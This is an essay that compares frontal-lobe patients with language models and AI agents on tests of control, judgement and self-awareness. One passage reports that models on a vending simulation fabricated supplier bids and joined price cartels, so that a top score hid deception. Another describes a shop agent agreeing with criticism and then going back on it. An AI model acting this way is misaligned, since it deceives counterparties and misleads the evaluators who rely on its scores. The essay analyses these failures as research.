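A text version of the task doesn't depend on vision. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models and people a range of written psychological tests. On its Stroop task, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% when word and colour matched to 92.5% when they did not, while the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of mismatched trials, which made up about 85% of their errors, compared with 4.2% of trials for people. Poor vision therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, a text version has to convey the colour in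 words, so it tests whether a model picks the right one of two written facts rather than how it handles a conflict between seeing and reading.

The effect appeared in every family of models in *CogBattery*, but it was much weaker in large ones. Overall, models gave the word about 33 percentage points more often than people did. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was 9 points, and only four of them showed it. If the transformer design itself prevented control, making transformers larger should not reduce the fault so much. Patel, Wang and Fan could reply that their claim is about long lists, and that a single mismatched word is the easy case.

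In September 2025 they tested later models on a smaller sample. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 got everything right when it wrote and ran code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models that accept images on 4,410 tasks covering seven kinds of conflict, including the Stroop task and five more realistic variants. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*.

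Success on one test of control also doesn't predict success on another. In a go/no-go task, people respond to most items but must hold back when a particular one appears. In *CogBattery*, people responded wrongly on 21.4% of those trials, while the nine large models never did. A written task removes the time pressure and physical movement that make holding back hard for people, so the perfect scores may mean little. Zhang, Qiu and Zhao similarly found in *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models* that GPT-4o matched human performance only in some respects.

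### Sorting cards without finding the rule

De Langis and colleagues chose card sorting because it requires people to find a rule, hold on to it and then give it up. They gave the test as text to six openly available models and as images to two more. Each model sorted 102 cards, and each rule applied for 10 to 15 cards at a time and was used twice. The first prompt was adapted from the human instructions. The second added an explicit strategy, which was to keep the rule after a correct answer and change it after a wrong one. The third set out the same advice under headings.

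| | Correct | Errors from following the old rule | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 77% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen2-72B, with strategy and headings | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, human instructions | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B, human instructions | 12% | 7% | 81% |

De Langis and colleagues observe that scores this low in a person would be consistent with clinical impairment. But the models' errors were almost the reverse of those made by Milner's frontal patients, who found a rule and could not abandon it. Every model had a lower rate of old-rule errors than the healthy adults, and nearly all the models' mistakes were of other kinds. On the human instructions, six of the eight models got between 30% and 34% right, and someone who chose one of the three rules at random for every card would get about a third right. So most of these models had probably not found a rule to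 perseverate on.

Llama-3.1-70B was a partial exception. Its accuracy rose a little in the turns after a new rule began, then fell sharply. Neuropsychologists use the term "failure to maintain set" when someone finds the right rule and then stops following it consistently. This differs from perseveration and resembles how GPT-4o increasingly failed to follow its instruction as the word list grew.

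De Langis and colleagues ran every model with 27 billion parameters or more at 4-bit precision to fit it on their equipment, so some of the larger models' failures may come from the kind of rounding damage that Izawa and colleagues measured.

Newer systems do far better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and let them reason before each choice. A rule ended after five correct cards in a row, and the score for a completed rule was

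score = 5 ÷ number of cards used

averaged over all the rules, with zero for any rule the player did not complete. Suppose every card distinguishes the three rules. A careful player who cannot foresee the changes gets the first card after each change wrong and then has to choose between the two remaining rules. With luck the rule takes six cards, which scores 0.83, and without it seven, which scores 0.71. The average is 0.77. Eleven human participants scored 0.78 on average, so they were making hardly any avoidable mistakes. On text, the best models reached or exceeded the human range. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had already claimed human-level card sorting for models that accept images.

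Haznitrama and colleagues also counted how often a model returned to a rule that feedback had already excluded, and how often it made mistakes after three correct cards in a row. When the weaker models sorted pictures of cards, most errors came after they had found the right rule. Some drifted away from it, and others went back to a rejected one. Going back to a rejected rule is close to perseveration, but the measure is broader than the clinical one because it counts returns to any excluded rule, not only the one that used to be right. Adding background colour as a fourth possible rule made both errors more common.

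These models did worse on pictures in all three of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests. In one test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must remember which boxes are empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information. Eleven people scored about 0.90 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but some still failed to work out from it what to do next.

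### Strong memory and reasoning before answering

In people, good memory and good control tend to go together. De Langis and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models, using several tasks that require holding information while doing something else. In the operation span task, for example, people check sums while remembering a number after each one. The models recalled between 92% and 99% of the numbers, compared with about 53% for people. Repeating 15 digits backwards was harder. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 83% of the time, and Qwen2-7B never did.

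The models' memory did not help them ignore distractions in the flanker task, which asks for the middle letter of a row such as B B C B B. People get 93% to 96% of such rows right. The models got between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. De Langis and colleagues ruled out one technical explanation by checking that the models received each letter as a separate token. Even when a model answered correctly, it assigned a lower probability to the right answer if the surrounding letters conflicted with it, much as people slow down on such rows.

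Step-by-step reasoning largely fixed this. With reasoning, and without running code, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conflicting rows rose from 47% to 91%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64% to 98.5%. However, the models often wrote thousands of tokens (fragments of text) to answer a question that takes people half a second. One model's output discussed whether "middle" might mean the third letter in the sequence. The models wrote just as much when all the letters matched, so the long reasoning was not limited to the difficult cases.

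Patel discounts both written reasoning and code, comparing them to a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the word. The comparison works for code that reads pixel colours, but it fits the flanker results less well, because a model that writes "the middle letter is C" has separated relevant from distracting information, which is the ability the test measures. De Langis and colleagues suggest that written reasoning might act as a central executive, the component of working memory that psychologists think selects and updates information.

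Reasoning did not reliably improve card sorting. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B sorted between 14% and 30% of cards correctly, depending on the prompt, and the ordinary version between 28% and 33%. Qwen3-8B reached 53% with the strategy prompt, against 39% for Qwen2-7B, but these are different generations of model, so reasoning may not explain the gain. Many chains of reasoning had not finished after 30,000 tokens, and some included cards that did not exist.

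One of Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains comes closest to the clinical gap between stating a rule and following it. The prompt had told the model to keep a rule after a correct answer. The model noted that the previous rule was count and that the feedback had been correct, then wrote, "But maybe the rule changed?" It reasoned its way out of the rule, whereas Milner's patients could say the right thing and still sort wrongly. De Langis and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on other kinds of problem, where doubting an answer often helps.

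### Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

Zhang's decimal examples show a different kind of gap. Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because 90 is greater than 11, which supports the opposite answer. It also gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. Yet when it explained the method, it used the same two numbers as an example and got them right.

In that example, the model's success in the lesson suggests that it had the procedure for comparing decimals but that the bare question did not trigger it, perhaps because numbers like 9.11 so often stand for software versions. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the wrong schema was selected. A simpler possibility is that the bare question allowed too little computation. In the lesson the model wrote the numbers out in full, padded 9.9 to 9.90 and compared digit by digit, which gave it more steps to work with. A transformer passes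 each fragment through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate at once. Writing 23 × 17 as 230 + 161 spreads the work over several steps, and Zhang cites a proof by Li and colleagues that such steps extend what a transformer can compute.

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking the model for one-word answers under two conditions. The first would describe the numbers as prices, which should favour the right schema without adding any steps. The second would use pairs of numbers that don't look like version numbers. If describing the numbers as prices corrected the error, competition between schemas would be the better explanation. If the model still got every pair in the second condition wrong, the better explanation would be that it lacked the means to calculate.

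Zhang also cites tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which adding an irrelevant clause to an arithmetic problem reduced models' scores by up to 65%. The clause doesn't change the arithmetic, so extra calculation cannot explain the drop. When no habit dominates, weak supervision would leave a system easily distracted by irrelevant material.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested how well models follow several constraints on a piece of writing. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a text in which paired parts had the same number of words, arranged as a palindrome. It drafted, counted and revised, and it evidently understood the pattern, but two-thirds of the pairs were off by one word. The paper attributes the errors to the choice of strategy, since models that found a mechanical shortcut did better than those that reasoned about the constraint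 explicitly. But no habit interferes with counting words, and poor counting would produce errors of one word, so the result is better evidence of weak arithmetic than of weak control.

The paper measures the difference between understanding and doing as

gap = average partial score − share of answers that satisfy the constraint completely

and reports a gap of about 50 points for a rule against repeating words, with a partial score of 78.6% and full compliance of 28.4%. Most of such a gap can come from the scoring. Suppose a writer keeps to a rule in each of 20 sentences with a probability of 95%. The average partial score is 95%, but the chance of a perfect text is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, a gap of 59 points. The writer has no separate stores of understanding and doing, only an occasional slip and many chances to make it. A long agent task multiplies the chances in the same way.

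In 2008, Duncan and colleagues found that goal neglect in people became more common when the initial instructions described more requirements, even if the extra ones never applied during the task. The difficulty seemed to come from building a mental summary of the whole task, which could leave out a requirement. A model is unlikely to lose a requirement in exactly this way, because its instructions remain in the input, but its internal representation of them could be incomplete. Researchers could test for this by adding requirements that never apply, since these would not add any work to the task.

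### A test that separates the kinds of error

Card sorting, the Stroop task and Duncan's signs each detect only some of the ways someone can fail to follow a rule. A single task for an AI agent could test for all of them. The agent would file 200 invoices in folders by supplier, with instructions to switch to filing by month after an invoice with a red stamp. Before the run, the experimenter would use a short trial to confirm that the agent can file by month. After the run, the experimenter would ask it what the stamp means.

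If the agent explained the stamp correctly but kept filing by supplier, it would be neglecting its goal and sticking to the old rule, as Milner's patients did. If it changed to filing by month and later slid back to suppliers, it would be failing to maintain set. If it began putting invoices in folders that fitted neither rule, length or overload would be the more likely cause. Filing by some other common office scheme, such as alphabetically by customer, would point to a habit from training, like the habit of reading the words in a Stroop list.

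The stamp should appear after 10 invoices in some runs and after 150 in others, to separate the effect of practising a rule from the effect of a long run. Some runs should also start with filing by month and switch to suppliers, in case the agent finds one scheme easier. Only half the runs should let the agent reason before each invoice. Based on the evidence from the flanker task and card sorting, reasoning would probably help an agent more with choosing the right folder for a single invoice than with noticing that the rule had changed.

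## Whether good test scores can hide poor decisions

An agent that files invoices under a stated rule has little to decide. Someone who runs a household or a business also has to choose what to work on, when to stop deliberating and which problem matters most. Standard tests leave out most of these choices, so a patient can pass the tests and still manage life badly.

### Patients who pass the tests

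E.V.R., the accountant who lost his savings and several jobs after surgery on his frontal lobes, did well even on tests that clinicians use to detect frontal damage. Loring and Meador report that he completed all six categories of a card-sorting test in 70 cards, close to the minimum of about 60. His memory score was 140, where 100 is average, and his answers to a personality questionnaire were normal. One examiner concluded that his troubles were emotional, not neurological, and that psychotherapy could treat them. At home, he sometimes spent whole days shaving and washing his hair. He refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets. His wife left him, and he remarried and divorced again.

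In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had lost his knowledge of how people behave. They asked him to suggest several solutions to a social problem, foresee the consequences of an action, plan the steps towards a social goal, predict how a scene in a cartoon would continue, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. He still had the knowledge when somebody else described the situation and asked the question, but none of the tests made him choose one option and face the consequences. Damasio later described a patient he called Elliot, whose history closely matches E.V.R.'s. After listing many good solutions to a problem, Elliot added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

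Loring and Meador also describe two people whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. As adults they stole, could not keep a job and neglected their children. Unlike E.V.R., they could not give the socially sensible answer when asked, presumably because they had never learned it. A language model has read a great deal about what people ought to do, so a good answer from it is weak evidence of how it will act when it is in charge of something.

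In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with head injuries involving the frontal lobes. The patients had IQs well above average and mostly good scores on the usual frontal tests. To measure their difficulties directly, Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street to buy a few small items, be in a certain place 15 minutes after the start, and find out several facts, such as the price of a pound of tomatoes. They also had to follow rules, such as not entering a shop except to buy something. None of the errands was difficult, but the patients broke more rules and worked less efficiently than healthy people. In an indoor test, they had 15 minutes for six simple tasks. This was too little time to finish them all, so the best plan was to do some of each, but the patients tended to spend too long on a few.

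Shallice and Burgess found that neither poor memory for the instructions nor poor motivation explained these results. They proposed that a healthy person who forms an intention also creates a marker, a kind of mental note that a later moment will require something out of the ordinary. Without the marker, the moment passes and the person carries on with the current activity. The errand patients had even less help than people who show goal neglect, because nothing on the street prompted them to switch tasks.

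### Whether emotion steers choice

Damasio explained E.V.R.'s decisions with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a faster heartbeat or sweating. Damasio proposed that the lower middle part of the frontal lobes learns to link that kind of situation with the bodily state. When a similar situation arises, the brain recreates or simulates that state, and the resulting unease or attraction marks some options as bad or good before the person has compared them all. The person then has only a few options left to consider.

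If damage breaks the link, every option feels much the same. That could explain why E.V.R. compared brands at length before buying even small items, and why he felt no warning against going into business with a man their firm had dismissed.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues built the Iowa gambling task to test this idea and published it in 1994. Players draw 100 cards from four decks, trying to win as much play money as they can. They don't know beforehand how many draws they will have.

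| Decks | Gain per card | Losses over ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes kept returning to A and B. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues also measured the players' sweating and asked them at intervals what they understood about the game. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, and to avoid those decks, before they could explain why. Three of the ten healthy players never worked out the rule but chose well anyway. None of the six patients showed the early sweating, and the three who worked out which decks were bad still chose badly.

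Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first half of this result in 2004. They suspected that the original questions had been too vague, so they had players rate each deck and estimate what it paid. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices, and their reports were right more often than their choices. Maia and McClelland concluded that nobody needs unconscious bodily signals to explain how healthy people play the game.

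Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis does not require the knowledge to be unconscious, and they could still point to the patients who knew the rule and broke it. But the order of the cards could also explain those patients' choices. Deck B's first loss comes on the ninth card, so after eight cards it has earned $800 and deck D only $400. To play well, people have to give up a choice that has been paying, which is similar to abandoning an old rule in card sorting. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the decks so that the bad ones lost money early. Patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people.

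Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions and made bad decisions despite good test scores. If he meant E.V.R. or Elliot, he was right about the scores and the decisions, but the cause was a tumour and its removal, not a stroke or an accident. Loring and Meador write that E.V.R.'s manners and temper remained appropriate and do not mention any loss of emotion, though Damasio described Elliot as strangely detached from his own misfortunes. Sutskever also goes too far in saying the man became bad at making "any decisions at all", since E.V.R. judged hypothetical cases well and made some of his worst decisions too readily.

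The more serious problem is with Sutskever's suggestion, drawn from the story, that emotions may act as a value function. That reading depends on something like Damasio's hypothesis, and the patients' card-playing may have a different cause. Shallice and Burgess also had patients who managed errands badly despite good test scores, and they explained this without appealing to emotion. We therefore cannot tell from good scores and poor management which faculty a patient or a model lacks.

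### An agent that ran a shop

The closest AI counterpart to the errands test is an experiment with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. The full history would not fit into the model's input, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes about its balance and plans.

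Claudius could do many of the individual tasks. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and it refused requests for harmful items. But it quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, then sold them at a loss. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in a neighboring fridge.

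In the episode most like E.V.R.'s case, Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and one of them asked whether this was wise when 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.00 and sells for $2.50, or about $1.88 with the discount. If one customer in a hundred gets the discount, the shop makes about $49 on a hundred drinks, but if 99 do, it loses about $12. Claudius replied that the employee had made "an excellent point." After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

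This looks like good judgement in conversation and bad judgement in practice, but the comparison with E.V.R. is imperfect. Models tend to agree with whoever has just objected, so Claudius's reply does not show that it had judged the discount for itself. The employee had also supplied the argument, whereas E.V.R. worked out sensible answers on his own. Anthropic does not report whether the plan was still in the model's input when the discounts returned. It calls learning and memory substantial challenges in this first phase, and suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

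In the later phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, described in a December 2025 follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and suppliers, and collect payment before ordering. It was instructed to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare during this phase.

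Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager doesn't seem to explain the improvement. It turned down over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole price. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

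Because so much changed at once, these results cannot show which change mattered. Even the customers' behavior had changed, as employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Some weaknesses remained. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In these cases the agents seem to have lacked a habit of checking whether a plan was allowed, and better access to stock prices would not have fixed that.

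### Simulated profits and a real shop

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, so a score can be compared with the real activity it is supposed to represent. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees. The headline score is an average over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182.

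The real shop did not do so well. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent $100,000 to open a store. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the agent hired two people but scheduled no one for opening day, though it got one of them to come in at the last minute. In April, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found no price tags, empty front windows, four copies of a book about mushrooms and far too many candles. *When an AI agent opens a new store* puts the shop's revenue at that stage at $2,000, much less than a month's rent. According to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), from September, the shop had no customers and was losing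 money fast.

Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent could do each task individually but that turning a profit might need something more strategic, a description that would also fit Shallice and Burgess's patients. The comparison with the record score is unfair, though, because the San Francisco agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model than Opus 5, and had to attract passers-by to an unknown shop. Its makers did not expect it to earn much. Many human shopkeepers also fail, and nobody gave a person the same money and lease for comparison.

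A high simulated balance can also hide another kind of bad decision. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids on the way to its record. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the earlier Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but scored worse. It still joined price cartels, though less often than they had. Ranking these models by final balance would put the ones that deceived people near the top. This is a fault in the measure that E.V.R.'s scores did not share, because they accurately reflected the abilities they tested.

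### Research agents that did the work and missed the point

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated technical skill from judgement more cleanly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables of data, no longer resemble the data it is used to. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

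The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. But Kirgis et al. gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

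The agents started with good ideas, including hypotheses like the authors' own early ones, but then made poor decisions about how to pursue them. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches on small tests, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that the approach could not work, with about 110 hours left. The author who reviewed its paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

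The agents also received plenty of criticism along the way. A second agent, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues would later raise, but mixed them with minor complaints. The main agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Changing only the wording after fair criticism resembles what the shopkeeper did when it agreed about the discount and then went back to it. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make a paper look better.

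A rerun of the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on different software produced a similar failure, though this agent overspent, whereas the earlier ones had underspent. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, while the earlier agents had relied mainly on artificial ones.

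Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. A larger limitation is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, whereas the original authors had spent months on them. The rejections alone could therefore reflect the difficulty of the task. The unused time and money are better evidence of poor judgement, because a researcher with 110 hours left and a weak result would normally try something else.

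### Three explanations for the gap

The results from the shop and the research projects are both consistent with Sutskever's suggestion that the agents lack a value signal while they work. Without one, an agent would not sense that a line of research was going nowhere or that a sale was a mistake. Barkan and colleagues' repair experiment also supports this suggestion, since most models did not become much better at recognising their failures as they worked. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, a reviewing agent judged the work throughout but nearly always rejected it. Near-constant rejection could not show the agents which of two directions was better. The list of faults gave each one equal weight, so the agents had information about their faults but could not tell from it which to fix first.

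Alternatively, training may have prepared the models for work that a program can check. The research agents succeeded at tasks where success is easy to check, such as getting a program to run or stopping a computer from crashing, but failed at choosing what was worth testing. Sutskever's over-practised student would show the same pattern. Anthropic also suspects that what training rewarded is to blame, but its suspicion is about helpfulness. Rewarding models for pleasing customers would not explain why an agent abandons a hypothesis too early.

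Missing context is the most ordinary explanation. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays an example from a café that Andon Labs opened with another agent in charge, where the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. A person in the kitchen would have seen that there was no stove, but an agent has to learn it from text. When the staff told the agent that they could not cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. Missing context explains the order better than it explains this suggestion, because by then the staff had told the agent about the problem.

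Context clearly mattered in the office shop, where Anthropic made each item's cost visible because the agent had been selling at a loss. It explains less about the Coke Zero, because a customer had told the agent about the free fridge. In the research projects, a software bug wiped the agent's working session and sent it back to its files 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues do not think this mattered, because both runs failed in the same ways. But the run with more resets got the lower score, and two runs are too few to settle the question. The agents also ignored limits they had acknowledged at the start, which could happen if the software dropped those limits when it condensed earlier text to save space.

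An experimenter could separate the explanations by replaying saved moments from a shop. The experimenter would first ask the agent about the problem as if it were someone else's, as examiners did with E.V.R.: "A shopkeeper gives 25% off to a group that makes up 99% of her customers. Should she?" If the agent gets this wrong, it lacks the knowledge, and there is no gap between knowledge and behavior to explain. If it gets it right, the experimenter would replay the moment when a customer asks for the discount, change one thing at a time, and count how often the agent grants it.

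| Change to the replay | If a value signal is missing | If training was too close to the tests | If context is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees its earlier decision to end discounts, with the reasons | Little change | Little change | Far fewer discounts |
| The agent also sees a forecast of the month's profit for each choice | Far fewer discounts | Probably fewer | Little further change |
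| The same choice, costs and records appear in an unfamiliar business, such as hiring out boats | Little change | More mistakes | Little change |

The profit forecast alone would not separate the first two explanations, because it turns an open decision into a choice between two numbers, much like a test question. The unfamiliar business would be needed to separate them. The experimenter should also replay each moment as a routine price review with no customer present. If the discounts then disappeared, the most likely cause would be the agent's readiness to please, and neither its memory nor its sense of value would need fixing.

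The same approach would work for the research agents, though it would cost more. Each agent could start from a saved point with its six hypotheses still open, and half would also receive the original authors' estimates of how promising each one was. If the agents with estimates ran larger tests and produced better papers, the agents could not judge on their own which ideas deserved the effort. If they instead gave up on the most promising hypothesis after one small test, better estimates would not be enough, because they would still be treating weak evidence as final.

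## Whether outside feedback restores awareness or control

C.C. watched her left hand lie still and went on saying that she had clapped, so seeing a failure is not always enough to make a patient notice it. Neurologists have looked for kinds of feedback that work better, and for ways to help patients who never notice. Similarly, people who use AI agents can try to get the agent to recognise its mistakes, or they can arrange the work so that something else catches them.

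### A patient who saw herself on video

LM was 76 when a stroke in the right half of her brain paralysed her left side. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) retells her case, which Fotopoulou and colleagues published in 2009. LM said she could walk and clap, and she described washing and dressing herself on the ward without help. The researchers filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played 90 seconds of it back to her. Straight afterwards she said she had not been very realistic and the video had changed her mind. A month later she was still aware of her paralysis. Her scores on tests of memory and executive function had not changed, but she now rated above average for depression.

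Patients like LM usually go on denying their paralysis when an examiner moves the paralysed arm into view. The video instead showed LM from the outside, and she watched it later, when she was not trying to move. On the comparator account, she then had no predicted movement to mislead her. One case cannot separate the effects of the outside view and the delay. Researchers could test the outside view alone with a live picture from across the room, and the delay alone with a recording made at the patient's own eye level.

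Anosognosia often fades by itself, so LM might have been aware after a month even without the video. But natural recovery is a poor explanation for a change within minutes.

Besharati, Fotopoulou and others tried the method on two more patients in *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014). One had recently had a stroke and watched recordings of herself over several sessions, first for her arm and then for her leg. The other had been unaware for much longer and had a single session, with recordings of herself and of someone else. Both improved immediately and dramatically, but the gains did not automatically extend to every ability. The researchers also built rapport with the patients and supported them emotionally, which may have helped.

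Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found only nine treatment studies published since 2006, covering 24 patients in total.

| Treatment | Patients | Effect on awareness of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Video replay (2009) | 1 | Immediate, still present after a month |
| Video replay (published online 2014) | 2 | Immediate, not for every ability |
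| Video feedback during rehabilitation (2024) | 1 | Dramatic, then relapse |
| Practice at failing and analysing the failure (2015) | 4 | Improved |
| Inducing negative emotion (2014) | 8 | Improved |
| Three treatments designed for neglect (2012) | 5 | Temporary, in one patient |
| Stimulating the balance organs (2013) | 1 | Immediate but short-lived |
| Electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex (2014) | 1 | Temporary |
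| Prism glasses (2018) | 1 | None |

Kim and colleagues conclude that video replay and learning from errors work better and more consistently than treatments aimed at neglect. That may be right, but the evidence for these two methods comes from eight patients, one of whom relapsed, and none of the nine studies was a randomised trial. Researchers are also more likely to write up a patient who recovers than one who doesn't.

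Awareness of a deficit can be distressing. Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, reports that negative emotion changed patients' awareness of their paralysis, while positive emotion did not. LM's higher depression score fits with this, though one patient's score can rise for many reasons, including the paralysis itself.

### Asking about the paralysis from someone else's point of view

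An examiner can offer a patient an outside view without a camera. Beccherle and colleagues give the example of telling a patient that the doctor says she cannot move her leg, then asking what she thinks. The examiner might also ask her whether he could move his own arm if he were in her condition.

In *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, Besharati, Jenkinson and colleagues (2022) compared 17 patients with anosognosia for paralysis and 17 patients with right-hemisphere strokes who did not have it. The anosognosic patients were more aware of their own paralysis when answering questions phrased from a third-person point of view than from a first-person one. The other patients showed no significant difference. In a second experiment, both groups judged the abilities of a stooge posing as another patient. The anosognosic patients were somewhat less accurate than the others, though the difference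 did not quite reach significance, and the point of view made no difference.

This experiment shows how the form of a question affects the answer, not whether the patients stayed aware afterwards. An answer to a third-person question may also reflect deference. *Restoring awareness* quotes a patient, ED, who said the doctors had told her she had had a stroke, and that she wasn't so sure but they were the experts. She had accepted the fact on trust, which is some progress, since a patient who trusts her doctors may accept treatment, but it is different from noticing that her arm does not move.

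### Knowing, noticing and anticipating

In 1989 the psychologist Bruce Crosson and colleagues, who worked with people recovering from head injuries, distinguished three kinds of awareness. Intellectual awareness is knowing that one has a deficit, as when a man with a poor memory tells visitors that he forgets things. Emergent awareness is noticing the problem as it happens, as when he realises in the shop that he has forgotten what he came for. Anticipatory awareness is expecting the problem and acting to prevent it, as when he writes a list before he leaves home.

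Crosson and colleagues arranged types of awareness as a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the base and anticipatory awareness at the top. The order is plausible but not strict, since some patients in the bedside interview notice a failed movement without having known of the deficit.

The distinction helps describe what a treatment has achieved. LM's remark after the video shows that she now knew of her paralysis. A nurse would also want to know whether she noticed the problem when she reached for a cup, and whether she called for help before getting out of bed. The last matters most for safety, since Kim and colleagues list a higher risk of falling among the consequences of anosognosia.

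Crosson and colleagues also matched ways of coping to the kind of awareness each requires. Patients who use a strategy only when trouble is likely must be able to anticipate it, while those who respond once it appears have to notice it. A fixed habit, such as writing down every appointment, requires only knowing that one forgets. If someone else arranges the patient's surroundings, the patient needs no awareness.

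### Help that does not wait for insight

Reminder systems come closest to that last kind of help. In 2001 the psychologist Barbara Wilson and colleagues published a randomised trial of a paging service with 143 people who had problems of memory, planning or attention, mostly after a head injury or stroke. A computer sent each person reminders at set times, for example to take medicine or leave for an appointment. Half the participants had the pager for the first seven weeks and half for the next seven. More than 80% of those who finished the trial carried out significantly more of their everyday tasks with the pager than they had before.

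Most of those who improved kept some of the gain for seven weeks after returning the pager. A later analysis by Jessica Fish and colleagues found that people with head injuries tended to keep their gains, while people who had had strokes tended to fall back. The difference seemed to be related to their executive abilities. The reminders had therefore established a routine for some patients, while others still needed the pager.

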